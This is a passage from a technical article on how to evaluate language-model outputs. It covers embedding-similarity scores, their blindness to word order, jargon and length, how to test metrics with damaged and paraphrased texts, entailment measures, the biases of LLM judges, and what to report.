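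Chavan and colleagues also report cosines of 0.72 to 0.98 between shuffled and original texts for MPNet, and similar values for DistilRoBERTa. These are weaker evidence than they seem, because the encoders had first been trained to sort texts into categories, and the cosines may mostly reflect whether a text kept its predicted category. For questions, the average MPNet cosine was 0.749, and 77.8% of the texts kept the same predicted category after shuffling. For news, the figures were 0.98 and 98.4%.

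Pooling is one reason models miss differences in word order, and training may be another. *Out of Order* (2020) tested models trained to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. More than 83% of the models' correct answers stayed the same after the words in one question were shuffled. Training had apparently given the models little reason to use word order.

In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) built a sentence-embedding model that ignores word order. They averaged the vectors that a sentence encoder, GTE-base, produced for each word across 100 sentences. They then refined these fixed word vectors, partly by training them to reproduce GTE-base's similarities. To embed a new sentence, the model looks up the vector for each word and averages them. Any two sentences with the same words therefore have a cosine of exactly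 1, including the metformin reference and its reversal.

Even so, its scores on standard similarity tests were close to those of a MiniLM encoder. These are Spearman correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100:

| Test | Fixed word vectors | MiniLM-L6 | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS14 | 75.9 | 75.6 | 80.1 |
| STS16 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 85.0 |
| STS Benchmark | 79.2 | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| BIOSSES (biomedical sentences) | 80.3 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
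| SICK-R | 68.0 | 77.6 | 79.4 |

The gap is widest on SICK-R (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), which is named for meaning that depends on how words combine. An encoder can score well on the other tests without using word order at all, so its published similarity score is poor evidence that it can detect incoherent text.

Work on a simpler problem suggests that training can make a model sensitive to order. *Symphonym* matches different spellings of place names, where letter order matters. In the first version described in *Symphonym* (2026), 70.5% of randomly rearranged names passed the cutoff for a match, compared with 83.7% of genuine variants. The paper attributes this to training that never included rearranged names as wrong answers. The current version ranks a genuine variant above a rearrangement of the name 95% of the time. For sentence encoders, the equivalent would be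 more training on scrambled and reversed sentences as hard negatives.

### Topic and specialist vocabulary

Because contrastive training mostly separates texts on different subjects, two papers on metformin are likely to start out close together whatever they conclude. A simplified model shows the consequences. Let $t_x$ be the share of text $x$'s squared length that lies in the direction common to its field, and let $c$ be the cosine between what remains of the two embeddings. Then

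$$\cos(x, y) = \sqrt{t_x t_y} + \sqrt{(1-t_x)(1-t_y)}\; c$$

If the share is 0.7 for both texts, their cosine is 0.70 even when the remaining parts have nothing in common ($c = 0$). Only the other 0.30 can reflect what is specific to the two texts.

The proposed remedy could inherit the jargon problem in this way. Suppose a technical reference has a share of 0.7. A vague candidate full of the field's terms might also have a share of 0.7 but match the specific content poorly, with $c = 0.2$, which gives a cosine of 0.76. An accurate paraphrase in plain language might have a share of only 0.2 but match the content well, with $c = 0.7$, which gives a lower cosine of 0.72.

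These numbers are invented. A good encoder may recognize that "the drug makes the liver release less sugar" belongs to the same field as the technical version. In Kaster and colleagues' analysis, SBERT also depended much less on shared words than BERTScore did. Nobody appears to have directly tested the effect of jargon on either embedding similarity or overlap scores, so the problem is plausible but unproven.

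The BIOSSES results show that general encoders can handle specialist sentences, though not all do so equally well. The MiniLM encoder scored almost the same on BIOSSES as on the STS Benchmark (81.6 and 82.0), while SimCSE fell from 84.2 on the STS Benchmark to 68.4 on BIOSSES. But an encoder can get a high correlation by separating sentences on different subjects. In most evaluations, every candidate is on the right subject, so the score has to distinguish between texts on the same subject.

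One possible fix is to subtract the average embedding of many texts from the same field before taking the cosine. In the simplified model, this would remove the common direction and leave $c$. In related work, Wada and colleagues discarded the directions in which sentence embeddings vary most and found that this removed information irrelevant to meaning. An evaluator would have to test whether such a correction helps to compare good and bad answers in a specialist field.

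### Style

Mahajan and colleagues found that turning a sentence into an exclamation moved its SBERT embedding as far as negating it did. Putting the sentence into the passive moved the embedding almost as far as replacing a word with its antonym. Some of the exclamations probably changed more than the tone, but a score that changes as much with tone as with contradiction is hard to interpret.

Style can also raise a score. When Nam and colleagues made two notes on pupils' mathematics more formal, the similarity between the notes rose sharply. A candidate in the same register as the reference may therefore score higher than an equally good one in a different register.

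*PTEB* (2025) measures the effect of wording on a larger scale by having language models paraphrase the texts in existing benchmarks. The average score across encoders fell on 18 of 20 datasets. Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would lower scores for a legitimate reason. A developer can check the effect on a single evaluation by paraphrasing some references and seeing how much the scores change.

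### Length and missing endings

Encoders can handle very short texts poorly because they learn mostly from sentences and passages. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) found that Qwen3-Embedding-8B did poorly on single words, while the much smaller all-mpnet-base-v2 did well. This matters for evaluations where the right answer is a name or term.

In long texts, averaging dilutes a single wrong word, as it does in BERTScore, and it may also protect candidates that stop too early. Suppose the two halves of a reference have embeddings of equal length with a cosine of $c$, and the embedding of the whole is their average. A candidate that copies only the first half then has a cosine with the whole reference of

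$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

A candidate that contains only the first half of the reference can still score highly if the reference's embedding is roughly the average of its two halves' unit-length embeddings. If the halves have a cosine of 0.8, which is plausible for two parts of one technical report, the candidate scores 0.95. It could lack the entire conclusion and still score higher than a complete answer in different words. A real encoder processes the whole text at once, so this score is only approximate, and no published test seems to measure how much the cosine falls when an ending is missing. Matching the texts passage by passage would reveal the missing text.

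### Why a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning

Typical cosine similarities vary greatly between encoders. For sentence pairs that people rated between 0 and 0.2 for similarity, Cao found cosines of 0.2 to 0.8 with most encoders, but 0.6 to 1 with the E5 family. Two sentences on different topics can therefore have a cosine of 0.8 with an E5 encoder.

The best similarity cutoff can also change with the task and the text, even when the encoder stays the same. Kersting and colleagues used SONAR to look for unsupported answers about federal regulations and for new sentences in a collection of literature. The best cutoffs were cosines of about 0.80 for the regulations and 0.58 for the literature, though the difference between the tasks may explain part of the gap. In Frias's data, with the encoder and task both fixed, the best cutoff differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs that used similar words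 and pairs that used different words.

LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models, includes an evaluator that by default accepts an answer if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the reference's is at least 0.8. On Frias's texts, this rule accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

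Frias also tried to correct the cosine similarity for the number of shared words. The corrected rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on acceptable and unacceptable texts) was 75% on one set of texts but only 53% on a set written separately. The relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets, so a pass mark that works on a developer's own examples may fail on someone else's.

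Closeness in the embedding space may not even mean shared content. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared different vectors for the same sentence, including the average of its token vectors and the vector of the opening marker. In DeBERTa and Electra, these two vectors had cosines near 0 but did about equally well on a benchmark of 216 language tasks. In RoBERTa, they were very close together but performed very differently.

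A system trained to recognize sentence structure from one kind of Electra vector could also recognize it from the other. Two vectors can therefore carry the same information in the same form and still have a cosine similarity near 0. Nastase and Merlo conclude that the information lies in weighted combinations of entries, which cosine similarity misses because it treats all entries alike.

They studied BERT and its relatives without contrastive training, so their results don't show that cosines from a sentence encoder are meaningless.

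## Choosing and testing a measure for a particular evaluation

A score that works for news summaries may fail on legal answers, and the ranking of encoders changes from one test to the next. A developer therefore has to test a measure on texts like the ones it will score. The work can go in this order:

1. Name the quality that matters, such as coherence or factual accuracy.
2. Decide whether a reference text can represent that quality.
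3. Pick a few candidate measures, including a cheap one such as ROUGE for comparison.
4. Take some good texts and make damaged and reworded versions of them.
5. Check whether each measure scores the sound version above the damaged one.
6. Compare the measures that pass with people's ratings of single texts.

Similarity to a reference answer indicates quality best when there are few ways to answer well. "When did the bridge open?" has one right answer, but a request for advice on closing the bridge has many good ones. To check this, a developer can ask two competent people to answer the same questions independently and score one set of answers against the other. If those scores are no higher than the scores of known bad answers, the reference isn't a useful standard.

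The choice of measure also depends on which quality is being evaluated. A reference text can serve as a checklist for completeness, but the source document is often a better standard for factual accuracy. Coherence depends only on the candidate text, so a reader can judge it without a reference.

A measure needs testing even when it was designed for the task. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* reports that SARI and SAMSA, two scores designed for text simplification, had the worst correlations with human judgement in the track, a competition to rewrite medical abstracts for lay readers.

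### Damaged and reworded texts

Suppose the reference is "Metformin lowers hepatic glucose output. As a result, fasting glucose falls. Insulin secretion does not rise." A developer could make five versions:

| Version | Text | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences shuffled | "As a result, fasting glucose falls. Insulin secretion does not rise. Metformin lowers hepatic glucose output." | No |
| Terms kept, links broken | "Metformin is relevant to hepatic glucose output. Fasting glucose is also important. Insulin secretion is another factor." | No |
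| One claim negated | "Metformin lowers hepatic glucose output. As a result, fasting glucose falls. Insulin secretion rises." | No |
| Technical paraphrase | "Because metformin reduces hepatic glucose output, fasting glucose drops without an increase in insulin secretion." | Yes |
| Plain paraphrase | "Metformin makes the liver release less sugar. This brings down blood sugar before breakfast, although the body makes no extra insulin." | Yes |

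Both paraphrases should score above all three damaged versions. The technical paraphrase is a control. If it scores above them but the plain paraphrase doesn't, the plain one's low score is more likely due to its vocabulary than to rewording in general.

Writing down the expected result before running a test makes it harder to explain away an awkward result afterwards. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) does this for summaries. For example, adding sentences from unrelated documents should lower a score, while expanding the summary without new information should leave it unchanged.

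Language models can write the versions, but someone has to check them, because a paraphrase meant to be harmless may change a fact. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used a second model to look for contradictions in seven kinds of rewriting. It found few contradictions in most kinds, but still recommends human checks for changes to a text's logic. A developer with 100 short passages can read every version.

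### Which two texts to compare

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, define two quantities for this kind of test. *Sensitivity* is the share of texts whose score falls after damage. *Stability* is 1 minus the average change in score after a harmless rewrite. With scores $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $N$ texts:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[s^{(i)}_{\text{worse}} < s^{(i)}_{\text{orig}}\big], \qquad \text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|s^{(i)}_{\text{orig}} - s^{(i)}_{\text{same}}\big|$$

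A developer needs both sensitivity and stability, since a measure that gives every text 0.5 has perfect stability and no sensitivity. But a measure can do well on both and still score bad texts above good ones. If it gives every original 1.00, every damaged copy 0.97 and every paraphrase 0.90, its sensitivity is 1 and its stability is 0.90, but it ranks every damaged copy above the sound paraphrases.

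Chen and Eger (2023), in *MENLI*, compare the damaged copy and the paraphrase directly. For a measure $m$ to pass, it must satisfy

$$m(\text{reference}, \text{paraphrase}) > m(\text{reference}, \text{damaged copy})$$

Chen and Eger test whether a score ranks a paraphrase of the reference above a damaged copy of it. The paraphrase uses quite different words, while the damaged copy stays as close as possible to the reference apart from one serious error. On translations into English, BERTScore was right 65.3% of the time, ROUGE 34.3% and BLEU 32.9%. Karpinska and colleagues tested translation scores by damaging an ordinary translation and comparing it with the undamaged one, and recent scores mostly got over 95% right. Chen and Eger attribute the difference to the choice of texts, because the undamaged translation's wording is no further from the reference than the damaged one's.

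### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose a developer has 100 pairs, each from a different source passage, and a measure picks the sound text in 90. Guessing would get about 50 right, and would land between 40 and 60 in roughly 95% of such tests. For the measure's true success rate, a standard 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

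With $\hat{p} = 0.9$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. The measure is clearly better than guessing, but it may still get one comparison in six wrong. Ten damaged versions of each of ten passages would also make 100 pairs, but they would provide much less evidence, because a measure that does badly on one version of a passage will probably do badly on the others.

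Two measures that judge 90 and 84 pairs correctly may be equally accurate. If they disagree on only ten pairs and the first is right on eight of those, ten flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

Results need separating by type of damage. Here are some invented ones for a single measure:

| Comparison | Correct out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
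| Technical paraphrase against shuffled copy | 90 | 83–94% |
| Plain paraphrase against shuffled copy | 35 | 26–45% |

A developer who ran only the first comparison would conclude that the measure detects disorder. In the second comparison, which uses the same shuffled copies, the measure does worse than guessing because it responds more strongly to a change of vocabulary than to disorder.

Such a measure could still compare two versions of a model that write in the same style, but it couldn't fairly compare a model that writes for specialists with one that writes for patients. A developer who used it to choose prompts would tend to get more technical prose. Adding a plain-language reference and keeping the higher of the two scores might help, though the developer would have to run the check again.

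Damaged texts are artificial, so the last step is to compare the measure with ratings of real outputs. The outputs should come from systems about as good as the ones under development, because a few terrible texts can inflate the correlation. Agreement across whole systems, as in Aynetdinov and Akbik's study of 12 models, doesn't show whether a measure works on a single answer. Experts who find rating difficult can instead pick the odd one out of three texts, as teachers did in Nam and colleagues' study.

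Ryan and colleagues found that about 80 ratings were enough to fit a combination of measures to a new task. Estimating how well a measure agrees with people takes more ratings. A Pearson correlation of 0.5 over 80 texts has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.65, which narrows to 0.41 to 0.58 with 300 texts. The developer should also set some ratings aside to test the chosen measure, because its high score on the texts used to choose it is partly due to luck.

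### Entailment and discourse measures

Chen and Eger's own proposal starts from *natural language inference*. A model for this task reads two texts and gives the probability that the first implies the second ($e$), that it contradicts it ($c$), or neither ($n$), with the three adding up to 1. For translations, they average the first probability over both directions:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[e(\text{reference} \to \text{candidate}) + e(\text{candidate} \to \text{reference})\big]$$

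A candidate that leaves out a fact no longer implies the reference, and one that invents a fact is no longer implied by it, so either error should lower the score. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in the direct comparison, and the correlation with human ratings of ordinary single translations:

| Measure | All errors | Errors of content only | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
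| BLEU | 32.9 | 27.2 | 0.380 |
| ROUGE | 34.3 | 28.7 | 0.425 |
| BERTScore | 65.3 | 60.9 | 0.620 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa model | 85.0 | 92.1 | 0.451 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa model | 86.6 | 92.3 | 0.439 |

The entailment measures were much better at catching wrong names, numbers, pronouns and negations. They mostly performed at chance on fluency errors, including jumbled words, and agreed less well with ratings of ordinary translations than BERTScore did. Combining the two kinds of measure worked better than using either alone. Weighting the entailment score 0.2 and BERTScore 0.8 improved on BERTScore's correlation with ratings by about 4% and on its accuracy on the damaged texts by about 24%.

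Entailment measures are a poor choice for coherence, however. Chen and Eger also ranked the summarization systems in SummEval, using several references for each article and averaging the scores. These are the Kendall correlations with experts' ratings of the systems:

| Measure | Coherence | Consistency with the source |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoScore | 0.676 | 0.279 |
| BERTScore | 0.618 | 0.221 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa model | 0.250 | 0.706 |
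| Entailment, RoBERTa model | 0.147 | 0.632 |

DiscoScore, a discourse measure, comes first on coherence here, although it came last in Aynetdinov and Akbik's study. But when Chen and Eger took the best score over the references instead of the average, its correlation with coherence fell to 0.279. In the direct comparison on summaries, it chose correctly only 33.4% of the time. That test is a little unfair to a discourse measure, because it contained errors of content and fluency rather than broken links between sentences. A developer who wants to use DiscoScore should first test it on texts with shuffled sentences and broken links between sentences.

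BERTScore's 0.618 for coherence is also much higher than the 0.21 that Fabbri and colleagues reported on the same dataset. Presumably the two studies used different models or handled the references differently, and neither number is very informative without those details.

### LLM judges with a stated criterion

An LLM judge is the most flexible alternative because the evaluator can tell it what to look for, which isn't possible with cosine similarity. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) uses one prompt to get a coherence rating from 1 to 5, with coherence defined as how well the summary is organized and whether its sentences build on one another. It uses a separate prompt for consistency with the source.

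A judge can also compare two texts, answer a yes-or-no question or list errors. Gao and colleagues describe BooookScore, which checks book summaries for eight types of coherence error. An error list takes longer to produce than a rating, but a person can check each item on it.

Judges did better than similarity scores on essay feedback, legal solutions and answers about rare diseases, but they don't agree well with people everywhere. Ryan and colleagues compared two with the best ready-made score for each task, which they picked from up to 48 using some of the human ratings. The Kendall correlations with people were:

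| Task | Best ready-made score | GPT-4o mini as judge | Qwen3-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.294 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.327 | 0.259 | 0.334 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.272 |
| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.069 | 0.025 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.276 |

Every number is low. Much stronger judges are now available, and only the first task had reference texts, so the other rows aren't evidence for BERTScore or ROUGE. They do show that it isn't safe to assume every judge is good enough.

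LLM judges also have biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for answers in certain positions, and says that rich formatting and invented references sway both judges and people. It also lists a failure to notice faulty reasoning when the final result is right, which matters a great deal for measuring coherence. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gives an example of length bias from network operations, in which a judge might prefer a long, vague troubleshooting guide to the one command that fixes the fault.

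Labels giving a response's date or author can also bias LLM judges. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges preferred responses dated 2025 to those dated 1950. They also favored responses attributed to experts, then other people, language models, and unknown authors, in that order. On a set of creative writing, swapping the dates changed GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 4. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found only a small general preference for human authors, but labels often had larger effects that depended on the context. Averaging over several models and runs removed some of the bias.

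A developer should remove authors' names, dates and filenames, present each pair of responses to the judge in both orders, and discard or average verdicts that change with the order. Asking about one quality at a time may also help. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute. They differed more in how much weight they gave each attribute.

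Agreement was below that average on some attributes, including factual accuracy (64.2%) and the correctness of the final answer (66.0%). Still, the average is some reason to collect a separate verdict on each attribute and choose the weights oneself. When Cao and colleagues fitted the weights to reference labels, the judges' average accuracy on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%. Naming the important attributes in the prompt gave less direct control, since each judge's own weighting still affected its verdict.

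### Do judges also favour technical language?

Replacing BERTScore with a judge wouldn't help much if the judge preferred jargon too. In the most direct test of this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be more technical at about the same length. For example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Three people then voted on each of 100 pairs.

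Four reward models (models that give each response a single score for use in training) ranked more than half of the jargon pairs differently from the crowd workers' majority vote. They scored the technical version higher much more often than people preferred it. The three LLM judges in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also departed from human preferences, but most strongly on length and vagueness. The evidence that jargon skews scores is therefore stronger for reward models than for LLM judges. Specialists might also have liked some of the technical versions better than the crowd workers did.

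The bias may come from the training data. In a sample of the data used to train the four reward models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Further training on pairs in which the jargon-filled answer was labeled as worse brought the models closer to the human votes.

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, looked for the same preference in research assessment. ChatGPT rated the quality of 99,277 journal articles from their titles and abstracts. For 500 articles in clinical medicine, its ratings had a correlation of 0.329 with the abstract's reading grade level, which is calculated from sentence and word length, compared with 0.124 for expert scores. The correlation was also higher for ChatGPT than for experts across the health and life sciences.

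The comparison is limited, though, because the individual "expert" scores were Thelwall's own estimates, and the study had only departmental averages for the full collection. Such averages are noisy estimates of the quality of single articles, which would weaken any correlation, including one with complexity. Better research may also need more complex abstracts. Kousha and Thelwall don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

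LLM judges look better when they are used to measure readability itself. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) found that three versions of an LLM judge were the top three readability measures it tested, and were more sensitive to specialized terms than a model trained for the task. On plain-language summaries of science, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also found that language models did better than standard readability formulas, with a correlation of up to 0.56 with people's judgments.

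*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) is more sceptical of language-model judges. By the standard formulas, abstracts at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, became harder to read between 1987 and 2024. Six language models rated them as about equally readable until 2022 and more readable afterwards. The paper attributes this to the models giving too little weight to difficult words and responding to the smooth style of AI-assisted writing. But no human ratings of these abstracts cover the four decades, so the formulas may be wrong instead.

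These results are consistent with each other if judges can recognize jargon but sometimes treat it as a sign of quality when told only to pick the better answer. That would be a reason to ask for coherence explicitly and to test the judge on the plain and technical paraphrases, as one would test BERTScore. A judge of coherence should rate the two paraphrases about equally.

### The practitioners' dispute

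Hamel Husain, who advises companies on evaluating AI products, argues in *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025) that generic similarity scores aren't useful for most applications. For example, an assistant for estate agents might suggest viewings of homes that aren't available. The suggestion may read just like a good one, but a few lines of code can detect the error. Husain recommends reading outputs to see what goes wrong, then writing a pass-or-fail check for each kind of failure, using an LLM judge where code can't decide.

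El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, go further and call BERTScore and ROUGE "often counterproductive" because these metrics reward resemblance to a reference instead of success for the user. Their argument draws partly on Husain's work, so it isn't fully independent.

On the other side, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, value scores that are cheap, repeatable and free of prompt choices. They trained small encoders to rate informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. These are learned ratings, not similarity scores, but the practical advantages are the same. The table gives the average error on a five-point scale, with time and cost per 1,000 texts:

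| Model | Average error | Seconds | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| mxbai-large encoder | 0.78 | 3.24 | 0.03 |
| Ettin encoder, 17 million parameters | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge | 1.01 | 312 | 0.35 |

The small errors are only limited evidence that the encoders rate text well, because people gave these texts an average of 4.33 out of 5, and a program that always answered 4.33 might also have a small error. The encoders were trained on GPT-4.1's ratings and probably share its biases. They were also worse than the judge on summaries, and Alam and colleagues expect large models to keep an advantage on long documents.

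Repeatability is a better reason than cost to choose embedding similarity over an LLM judge. A small judge can rate 1,000 texts for 35 cents, but a company may change or withdraw the model behind it. A developer who keeps a copy of an encoder can rerun an evaluation years later and get the same scores. Embedding similarity also has no prompt that the evaluator could adjust until the preferred system wins, although the evaluator could do this to some extent through the choice of encoder.

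Husain's criticism is persuasive for deciding whether an answer is good enough to show a user. Similarity can still do more limited jobs:

- **Screening.** A low score can send an output to a human reviewer. It shouldn't lead to automatic rejection, because correct answers in unexpected words also score low, and some high-scoring outputs need checking as well.
- **Diversity.** Husain accepts average similarity between outputs as a measure of variety. For $k$ outputs with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_k$, one can compute $1 - \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$, which is 0 when all the embeddings point in the same direction.
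- **Drift.** El Filali and Bedar note that when developers check whether an update has broken a model, the change in a score matters more than its level. Suppose repeated runs of an unchanged system have an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with its approved outputs. A fall to 0.84 after an update means that something has changed, and someone should find out whether the new outputs are better or worse.

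### What to report

Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, tried to reproduce the published results of four scores and found serious problems with three. They reproduced the results of the fourth, BERTScore, to within about 0.003. BERTScore's software also produces a short code that identifies the settings, which the designers of two of the other scores didn't provide.

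One problem was that papers reported weak results for competing measures. The paper that introduced BaryScore, another way to match BERT vectors, reported an average correlation with human ratings of 0.721 for BaryScore and 0.657 for MoverScore on one set of translations. When Chen and colleagues ran both, each got 0.720. BaryScore's apparent advantage may have come from the settings used for MoverScore, which the BaryScore paper didn't describe.

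The code for SentSim, which compares a translation directly with its source, read the wrong column of a data file by mistake, so the published correlations were with the translation model's own confidence, not with human ratings. Correcting this lowered one version's correlation for English to German from 48.40 to 6.15 (on a scale where 100 is perfect). Its average fell from 49.80 to 45.36, below that of a simpler method it had seemed to beat.

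Valid choices of settings can also change how well a measure agrees with human judgments. Turning off idf weighting in MoverScore usually changed its correlation with those judgments by less than 5%, but lowered it by more than 35% for one set of translations from German. On that set, idf weights computed from the test texts gave a Kendall correlation of 0.22, while weights from randomly chosen English text gave 0.17. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping such preprocessing to a minimum and, ideally, using the same preprocessing for every measure in a comparison.

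A report on a similarity score should therefore include:

| Detail | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Full name and version of the encoder and software | "RoBERTa" or "MPNet" can mean several different models |
| Layer, pooling method, and precision, recall or F1 | Each can change how texts rank |
| Idf weighting, and the texts behind the weights | The same word can have a large weight in one test set and a small one in another |
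| Rescaling, and its baseline | A raw 0.90 and a rescaled 0.90 are very different results |
| Input limit, and how many texts exceeded it | The score ignores everything after the limit |
| Number of references, and how their scores were combined | Taking the best match instead of the average can reverse a conclusion |
| Mean and standard deviation of the scores | A gap of 0.01 may be large or negligible |
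| Average score for mismatched pairs | It shows what unrelated texts from the same field get |

For an LLM judge, the equivalent details are the exact model, the full prompt, the order of the answers and the number of runs.

The mismatched pairs take almost no extra work, since the evaluator only has to score each candidate against the reference for a different item. Suppose a system's mean BERTScore is 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the mismatched pairs average 0.86. The typical answer then scores only one standard deviation higher against its own reference than against the wrong one, but a reader given only the 0.88 would probably think it was a good result.
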